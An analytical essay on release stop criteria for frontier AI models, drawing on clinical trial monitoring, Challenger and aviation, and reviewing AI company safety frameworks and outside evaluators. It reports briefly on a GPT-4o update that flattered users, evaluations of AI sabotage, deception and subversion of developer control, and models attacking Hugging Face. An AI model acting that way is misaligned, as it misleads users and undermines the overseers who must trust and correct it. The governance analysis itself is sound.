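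The company should adjust the buffer as it learns more. If testers repeat the hacking tests six months after release and find that users' tools have added 18 points instead of 10, the next model's warning level should fall from 20% to 12%. If the tools have added only 3 points, the level can rise to 27%, which will cause fewer needless reviews.

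## Who can stop a release, and when a rule may be overridden

If the outside testers get a harmful result from Model M, the head of security has to cancel the launch date the same day. But she works for the executives who chose that date, and they could overrule her or tell her to look at the result again. Drug trials have a similar problem, because the people who run them have usually staked money or their reputations on the drug. Since the 1960s, some researchers have dealt with this by giving the interim results to outsiders.

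### The people who see the results

A data monitoring committee is a group of independent experts who regularly review a clinical trial's results and recommend whether its sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, should continue, change or stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on these committees in 2006 and proposed a revision, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, in 2024. The revision is still a draft and not in effect, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, an article from the research-services company Advarra. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent, but the draft strongly recommends one whenever patients could die or suffer serious harm.

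A clinical trial's data monitoring committee is often the only group that sees how patients on each treatment are doing. The sponsor's executives can't explain away a bad interim result they don't know about, though they may pick up hints. Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* points out that committees often receive figures on a drug's benefits only if they ask. The sponsor then takes a request as a sign that the committee is worried about safety. Always sending the committee both benefit and safety figures removes this hint.

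The sponsor usually appoints the members, mostly doctors who know the disease, plus a statistician. They may take a fee for the work, but the FDA draft rules out any other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. It also advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment. For Model M, these rules would exclude many of the people the company might think of first, such as its own safety staff, who may own shares, and a prominent critic who wants the company to stop building such models.

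Before anyone analyses interim results, the committee and the sponsor agree on a charter that lists the questions the committee will address and the recommendations it can make. The committee doesn't redesign the trial after seeing the results. A separate group decides whether a particular patient had a heart attack, without knowing which treatment the patient received. The company could blind its two security experts in a similar way by mixing Model M's answers with those of an older, weaker model before the experts judge which are harmful. The experts wouldn't know which of their verdicts could delay the launch.

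A clinical trial's monitoring committee advises the sponsor, who decides whether to stop the trial. Sponsors seldom reject a recommendation to stop, partly because they can't easily keep the recommendation secret. Under US rules, the sponsor or the doctors running the trial must make sure the trial's ethics boards learn of significant new information, which can include the committee's recommendations. Those boards can then withdraw their approval. If an AI company ignored its advisers, there would be no comparable second body to withdraw approval.

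### Three trials that stopped for harm

In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its designers had planned to test only for a benefit, but its monitoring board added a boundary for harm. By spring 1989, after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo. This difference gives a z of about −3.9, twice as far from zero as the −1.96 threshold of an ordinary test. The board recommended stopping both drugs, and the investigators stopped them.

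The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as doctors expected. Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, also improved patients' test results. In the ILLUMINATE trial, which gave it to about half of 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease, it raised "good" cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25%. In late 2006, the monitoring board found that 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The rule was to stop the trial if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time, and the figure here was about 0.7%.

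Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million on the drug, and its chief executive was still praising it to investors two days before the trial ended. The company ended the trial on 2 December, the day it heard from the board. If executives with that much at stake had been tracking the deaths themselves, they might well have found reasons to wait for a few more months of data.

The monitoring board of the Women's Health Initiative faced a harder judgement because the treatment also had benefits. The trial gave 16,608 postmenopausal women either two combined hormones or a placebo. In 2000 and 2001, the board had the investigators tell participants about an early rise in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, but it let the trial continue because the overall balance was unclear. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 of the planned 8.5 years, the z statistic for breast cancer reached −3.19, crossing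 its harm boundary of −2.32. The plan also used a combined index of serious outcomes, so that one bad result would not outweigh larger gains elsewhere. This index suggested harm too, and the board recommended stopping the hormones.

For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were 8 more breast cancers, 7 more heart attacks or deaths from heart disease, 8 more strokes and 8 more clots in the lungs, but 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. The overall death rate was about the same with or without the hormones. Many doctors later argued that these results, from women with an average age of 63, had frightened younger women away from a useful treatment. In November 2025, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove several of the resulting warnings from the most prominent part of the label. The board could still have been right to stop the trial, because it had to decide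 whether healthy volunteers should keep taking the pills. Interpreting the results for women unlike those volunteers was a separate decision for doctors.

### A stop that nobody had planned how to reopen

Biogen ended its two trials of aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, in March 2019 under a futility rule that called for stopping if neither trial had at least a 20% chance of success. But the calculation pooled the two trials, assuming the drug would work about equally well in both. If one trial was going well and the other badly, pooling could push the better one's estimated chance of success below 20%.

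That appears to have happened. The futility analysis used data up to December 2018, but patients kept visiting their clinics for another three months. When Biogen analysed the fuller data, patients on the high dose in one trial, EMERGE, had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. In the other, ENGAGE, they had declined 2% faster. Biogen argued that ENGAGE failed largely because fewer of its patients had received the full high dose for long enough. That may be true, but Biogen developed this explanation after seeing which trial had succeeded.

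In November 2020, the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The agency still approved the drug in June 2021, citing instead its removal of a protein called amyloid from the brain, and three advisers resigned. In 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug.

The futility rule may have produced a false stop, and its designers had not agreed on what evidence would justify reversing one. Both sides therefore had to argue about the standard of proof after seeing the results. A new trial would have been the cleanest way to settle the question. For Model M, the criterion already requires something similar on a small scale, 300 new attempts after a repair.

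### The night before Challenger

In most fields, the people who run a project, rather than a committee of outsiders, decide whether a warning is serious enough to stop it. NASA's space shuttle had two booster rockets, built in sections by Morton Thiokol, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. In July 1985, after inspectors found serious damage to a seal, NASA manager Lawrence Mulloy imposed a formal constraint that should have prevented further launches until engineers had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for one flight after another. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that more senior NASA officials didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

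On 27 January 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was below freezing. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, thought the cold would stop the boosters' O-rings from sealing quickly enough. In a teleconference, they recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, objected that they were trying to create new launch criteria on the eve of a launch. He had a point, since nobody had written a temperature limit for the seals in advance.

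The Thiokol managers then left the call to confer for about half an hour. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted for launch without including the engineers, and the company withdrew its objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

The head of engineering later told the commission that Thiokol had to prove that night that it was not ready to fly, whereas it had always had to prove that it was. The engineers couldn't. Their charts left out most of the flights on which the seals came back undamaged, so the link between cold and damage looked weak. When NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify the concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

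A later analysis showed how much the missing flights mattered. In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used all 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 31°F. NASA could hardly have justified the launch with that figure. But if the contractor had been required to show that the seals were safe in the cold, the engineers wouldn't have needed it to stop the launch. The same choice arises for Model M. If the model is assumed to be dangerous, missing evidence delays its release.

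The commission also found that the officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching, or that its engineers still objected.

### Landing anyway

The Challenger decision was exceptional, whereas airline pilots disregard one of their stop criteria every day. An approach is stabilised if the aircraft is on course, at the right speed and rate of descent, and set up for landing by a certain height, typically 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. If it isn't, airline rules require the crew to go around (climb away and try again). According to the Flight Safety Foundation's 2017 report on why crews don't, about 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable, and crews continued to land in about 97% of those cases.

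Cockpit observers recorded a normal landing after about 87% of unstable approaches, an abnormal landing, such as one too far along the runway, after 10%, and a go-around after 3%. Accidents are far rarer. Airlines make roughly 35 million flights a year, about 1.2 million of them with unstable approaches, and have around 100 accidents of all kinds in a bad year. Even if unstable approaches caused all of those accidents, the risk would be less than 1 in 10,000 per unstable approach. A pilot who flies 300 approaches a year would continue about 10 unstable ones, or 300 in a 30-year career, and would very probably retire without an accident.

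Those small risks add up across all airlines, however. The Foundation estimated that going around could have prevented 83% of the accidents over a 16-year period in which an aircraft ran off the runway. Its survey of more than 2,000 pilots found that crews who continued had judged the risk to be lower and talked less about the problem than crews who went around. The crews who continued also expected little disapproval from their managers, and many pilots considered the criteria unrealistic. Going around has its own risks, and about one in ten reports of go-arounds described a potentially hazardous outcome.

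The Foundation recommended simpler criteria, more warnings between the two pilots during the descent, and a lower height at which pilots could no longer choose to continue, instead of just telling pilots to obey. That seems right, because a rule that 97% of competent professionals break is not working, and they may start breaking criteria that matter more too. An AI company could fall into the same pattern. If only a rare disaster would show that an override was a mistake, a company that overrides its criteria five times without trouble will come to believe that overriding them is safe.

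### Who sees, decides and publishes at AI companies

A drug company usually doesn't see its own interim trial results, while outsiders do. At an AI company, staff see the test results first, and the company decides how much to show outsiders.

OpenAI's main internal body for these decisions is the Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Like a monitoring committee, the group only advises, but its members work for the company whose product they judge.

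The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has more power. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that it could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. Of the bodies at the two companies, it comes closest to an independent group that can stop a release.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct influence over releases. Its members own no shares in the company, and they can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic (2023) has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy many times, and a version from April 2026 let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. It also required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. None of these powers lets the Trust vote on a particular release, but directors it elected could challenge the executives who approved one.

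Anthropic has shown outside reviewers a good deal, but sometimes too late for them to affect a release. In March 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. Anthropic had published its own version a month earlier, when the model was already in use. A May review by METR (2026) covered a report on the risk from AI that automates research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise that report, as it had revised the earlier one. Both reviews could improve Anthropic's reasoning, but a reviewer who is meant to influence a release must finish before it happens.

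Both companies have since brought in outside reviewers. In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access like that of its own staff, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the start of METR's access in October. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes, but it can require redactions.

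METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence they are missing.

Access still revealed something the public couldn't have found out. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the assessment, reports that Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public and private statements were both accurate, but readers of the public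 one would probably have imagined a smaller number.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. They involve METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

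| Body | What it sees | Power over a release | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Interim results for each treatment | Recommends; the sponsor decides | Nothing during the trial, but significant recommendations reach ethics boards |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Recommends; OpenAI's leadership decides | OpenAI publishes findings with each frontier release |
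| OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Unredacted findings from Transluce, among other material | Can delay a release | No public report required |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Regular briefings and any reviews it requests | Indirect, through the board | No public report required |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | None | Its conclusions; Anthropic can redact evidence |
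| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records of internal use | None | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected tests | None | Results on released models only |

As the last row shows, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about that work. If the team found that such a model was deceptive, the public would not hear of it before release, but the Safety and Security Committee would, because it receives the full findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee, which has the power to delay a launch. That access may be more useful than a paragraph in a public report.

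Several critics consider the OpenAI programme inadequate. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that assessors cannot see the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who has not been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might discourage people like the engineers at Thiokol, who had the most important information but whose managers had stopped passing it on. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

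In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

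These terms are still better than those for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under which each participating company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. But the new arrangements mostly settle who may inspect the companies' work and who may disclose findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), one of OpenAI's principles for assessors is that the company gets time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole, provided that the company doesn't release the model in the meantime.

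### When the numbers looked good

OpenAI's decision to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, depended on evidence that nobody had turned into a criterion. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed almost anything they proposed, including bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

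On 2 May, OpenAI published a detailed account of the decision. The update had done well in the company's automatic tests, and the small group of users who compared it with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

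The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because people tend to like being flattered. The test therefore rewarded flattery, the fault it needed to catch, much as a falling count of extra heartbeats had made the CAST drugs look effective. Training had probably contributed to the flattery too, since OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the figures looked good. It also promised to develop tests for flattery, let some users try updates early, and announce even small changes. The first change addresses the difficulty Boisjoly had. Experts often notice that something is wrong before they can measure it, so their warnings won't count in a process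 that accepts only measurements as evidence.

Giving every uneasy tester a veto would cause many false stops. For Model M, the company could instead let any two testers delay the release by one week without giving a number. They would have to use that week to turn their concern into a test. Before they ran it, the company would agree on what result would justify a longer delay.

### Terms for an override

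The criterion for Model M lets the company loosen the rule if it has strong new evidence and publishes the change, but does not specify who judges the evidence. The figures for the earlier test, which caught 80% of dangerous cases, show how accurate that judgement would have to be. Of the 114 models that failed the test, 98 were harmless and 16 dangerous. If a panel reviewed all 114 and released every harmless model and one dangerous one, the 99 releases would bring 9,900 units of benefit and 10,000 units of loss, slightly more harm than good. If it released only half of the harmless models, the losses would exceed the benefits once it released more than about 3% of the dangerous ones. Few panels could be that accurate, so overrides should be rare.

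The executives who want the launch should not decide whether to override a rule that would stop it. Before testing begins, the company could appoint a panel of three outsiders who own no shares in it or its competitors and receive the same fee whatever they decide. One might be a security researcher and another might run a hospital's network. They would see the testers' full records, and an override would need the agreement of both the panel and the head of security. If they disagreed or didn't reach a decision, the release would wait.

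The launch team would have to make its request in writing, describing the new evidence, explaining why that evidence is at least 16 times as likely if the release is harmless as if it is dangerous, and including every relevant test result. The last requirement comes from the Challenger charts, which were misleading because of the flights they left out. The team would also have to name something that could happen after release that would prove the team wrong, so that the company would know when to withdraw the model.

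Ordinary amendments need notice, so the company could publish any change to the criterion at least two weeks before the testers make their first attempt. Later changes would apply only to the next model unless they made the rule stricter. The company could also agree in advance when it would reconsider the criterion. OpenAI has done something similar for cases where a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before relaxing its own requirements, it has promised to confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. The weakness is that the leaders making those checks would also benefit from the result.

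Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed, poorer tests. The reason may be good, and publishing it let outsiders judge it. But a company that has missed a deadline has an interest in extending it, so somebody else should approve the change.

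Anyone who took part in the tests or the decision should be able to add a signed dissent, and the panel and the board should receive it unedited. Managers should not decide whether to pass it on. Nobody told the officials who approved the Challenger launch about the engineers' objections. The company also has to protect dissenters. Anthropic's policy prohibits retaliation against staff who report possible breaches of its safety rules, and in 2026 the company extended this protection to informal inquiries.

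Stopping should be easier than restarting. At many airlines, either pilot can call for a go-around, and the other must comply and discuss it afterwards. Similarly, the engineer on duty can suspend Model M without anyone else's approval, but reopening it after a serious incident should require the panel's approval. To keep mistaken suspensions short, the panel would have to meet within two days.

The company should publish how many times a model failed a criterion and how many of those failures it overrode. A test that catches 80% of dangerous cases is worth nothing if the company ignores one failure in three at random, so the company should act well before overrides reach that rate. If the company overrides the same criterion twice, the panel could require it either to show that the criterion is too strict and rewrite it for the next model, or to follow the criterion again.

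## What frontier AI companies have committed to

Outsiders can examine a company's frontier safety framework as they would the criterion for Model M, by asking what the company measures, which result triggers action, what it must then do, who decides, and how it can change the rule.

### Five frameworks as stop criteria

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is in its second version, from April 2025. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and xAI published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and has since replaced it with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The table shows Meta's original rules.

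| Framework | Measure | Threshold | Required action | Who decides | How the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Tests and other evidence, in a Risk Report every three to six months | Four capabilities, covering chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, and automated research | Maintain stated safeguards; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
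| OpenAI (April 2025) | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse a decision | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Early-warning tests | Critical capability levels in areas such as cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Safety case before general release | Internal governance body | Company revises it |
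| Meta (February 2025) | Experts' judgement of how much the model helps with catastrophic scenarios | High: helps significantly. Critical: would "uniquely enable" a scenario | High: no release. Critical: stop development | Senior leaders | Company revises it |
| xAI (August 2025) | Scores on chosen tests | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests; gives dishonest answers less than half the time on an honesty test | Meet the limits before deployment | Staff "risk owners" manage each risk | Company revises it |

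xAI's framework is the only one of the five that sets pass marks on particular tests. The marks are easy to check but lenient. If criminals had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer each time they asked, they would have a better than even chance of getting at least one in 14 attempts. The honesty test measures how often a model contradicts what it believes when pressured to, and a model could do so 49% of the time and still pass.

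The other companies mostly describe dangerous capabilities in words, so someone has to judge whether test results match the description. That leaves room for a launch team to argue that a weakness is minor. When Anthropic dropped fixed tests in 2024, it explained that its best tests changed often and that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or prove too strict. But a company can keep a general threshold in its framework and still set the test for each model a few weeks before running it, as the company behind Model M did.

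Each framework would apply differently to Model M. OpenAI would assess the model against its High and Critical levels for cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind would require a safety case if the model reached a critical level. None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns hacking, although the company could add that danger to a Risk Report. Meta's 2025 rules would have stopped development only if Model M would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning one that criminals could not otherwise cause. They would not have stopped it if a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible.

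Each company can change its rules without an outsider's consent. Anthropic has the most formal procedure for changes, but it may publish a new version on the day the rules take effect, whereas the company behind Model M must publish changes at least two weeks before testing begins.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, because the document, written mostly in 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The company was still applying version 2 to its Astra model on 1 September, and four weeks later it wrote that it was working on a framework for its new training practices. It does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December. Until it does, version 2 contains the clearest instruction to stop in any of the current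 texts. If a model reaches the Critical level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, the company must "halt further development".

### How Anthropic gave up its pause commitment

Anthropic once had a similar rule. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. It restated this in version 2, from October 2024, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

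Anthropic began to loosen the details of its commitment before giving it up. Version 2 of its policy removed requirements to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation and to keep a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each higher safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It gave a reason for each change, usually that research had made a method outdated or that nobody could yet calculate the right figure. The reasons are plausible, but each change left outsiders with fewer specific promises to check the company against.

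Version 3.0, published in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic believes that a developer of such models should make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not steal the weights, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish what it finds.

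Anthropic now sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system for finding ways past the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing the system with several months of outsiders' findings. The goal had a measure, a threshold and a date, which is more than most of the capability thresholds have. But Anthropic calls its goals "not hard commitments", and missing this one would not have required it to stop anything.

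Risk Reports are the other main addition. In each report, Anthropic has to describe the remaining danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it concludes that AI is imposing a high risk on the world, but justifies going ahead partly because rivals would impose much of that risk anyway, it also has to compare its models with its rivals' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Needing their approval is a real obstacle, but Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a regular schedule instead of with each new model, so it can release a model without waiting for a report.

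### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix about competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also declare the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, probably because of automation. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain, doubling the speed would bring two years' gains in one, or an 81-fold gain.

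| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
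| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that it could afford | To make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but not necessarily to delay |
| Several companies have such models, and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it may choose to |

The situation in the last row seems the most likely, because frontier companies are close together and differ in how careful they are. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic has no duty to delay if evidence about rivals is missing, whereas missing evidence delays the release of Model M.

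These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met the automated-research threshold. An evaluator with access to several companies could supply some of the missing evidence about rivals if its contracts allowed it to compare the companies.

### Would one company's pause make the world safer?

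Anthropic gives the following argument for dropping its unconditional promise:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. Society should care about that total risk rather than the risk from one company.
3. If a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace.
4. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
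5. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe, so no company should promise to pause whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not arisen when it wrote the policy, but it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop its own training.

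Few people would dispute that several companies contribute to the risk or that the total matters, so the argument depends mainly on how much more dangerous the rivals would become if one company stopped. Suppose that holding Model M back raises the chance of a disaster caused by rivals by d. At the premortem's estimate of 1.4%, releasing Model M loses 40 units on average and holding it back loses 10,000d, so release is better only if d is more than 0.4 percentage points. If Model M's own chance of causing a disaster were 5%, release would lose 400 units, and d would have to be more than 4 points. The argument therefore works best for a model that is only slightly too dangerous and gets weaker as the danger grows, even though extremely dangerous models matter most.

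Nobody has measured d, and it could be negative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. If practices spread this way, a pause might spread too. Amodei would probably reply that a company has more influence when it leads, and that it may lose its lead if it pauses. He thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

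Critics reply that a promise isn't a commitment if a company can drop it because of competition. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so the promise was only useful if it would hold under competitive pressure. If a company will always continue when its rivals do, the rivals gain nothing by waiting for it. Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry in TIME, that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never reach a point that sets off an alarm.

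Anthropic's change has some merit. Leaving in place a promise it no longer intended to keep would have misled governments and the public, and the company dropped it openly, with reasons, instead of waiting until a model was ready to launch. A promise to stop if others stop can also work better than an unconditional one because it rewards rivals for being careful, but only if the companies can check on one another.

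On balance, the argument justifies an exception for rivals' behaviour but not dropping the general rule. Version 2 already let Anthropic lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without comparable safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Anthropic then had to pause unless it could show that this exception applied, whereas now it may continue unless it has the evidence that would require a delay.

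### How other companies treat their rivals

OpenAI's framework still has a general rule, with an exception for when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To use the exception, OpenAI must check the effect on overall risk and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Anthropic's policy sets no such minimum when a rival is careless. But OpenAI's minimum falls with the rival's standards. If the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this condition with very weak ones, and only its own judgement about the overall risk would stop it from doing so.

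Google DeepMind also said in the February 2025 version of its framework that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant developer uses them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules.

The companies could escape this problem by agreeing on the same limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026 by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful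 companies will fall behind, and it says its own pause in September had "a real competitive cost".

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it at every stage of training, and it does not depend on how well testers elicit the model's abilities. But a company would have to keep the test text out of its training data, and the score is a poor guide to what a model can do once users connect it to better tools. Two models that predict text equally well could have very different safeguards. A company might use perplexity to decide when a model needs closer examination, but could not use it to determine whether Model M was safe to release.

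The proposal also lacks most of the other parts of a stop criterion. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin notes that the post does not give a figure, name anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the companies later agree on a first threshold, because each would then have to prove something before it could continue. For now, no company could break the proposed rule because nobody has set the limit.

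### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks and decides whether to deploy. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework.

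The law requires a company to publish and follow a framework, but doesn't require the framework to include a stop criterion. The company behind Model M would break the law if it put the 300-attempt criterion in its framework and then released the model after a failed test, but not if it had never published the criterion. A company can also amend its framework, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes promises more reliable but gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones. Even a specific promise may fall outside the law if the company makes it in a voluntary policy that is separate from its legal one. Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break California's law.

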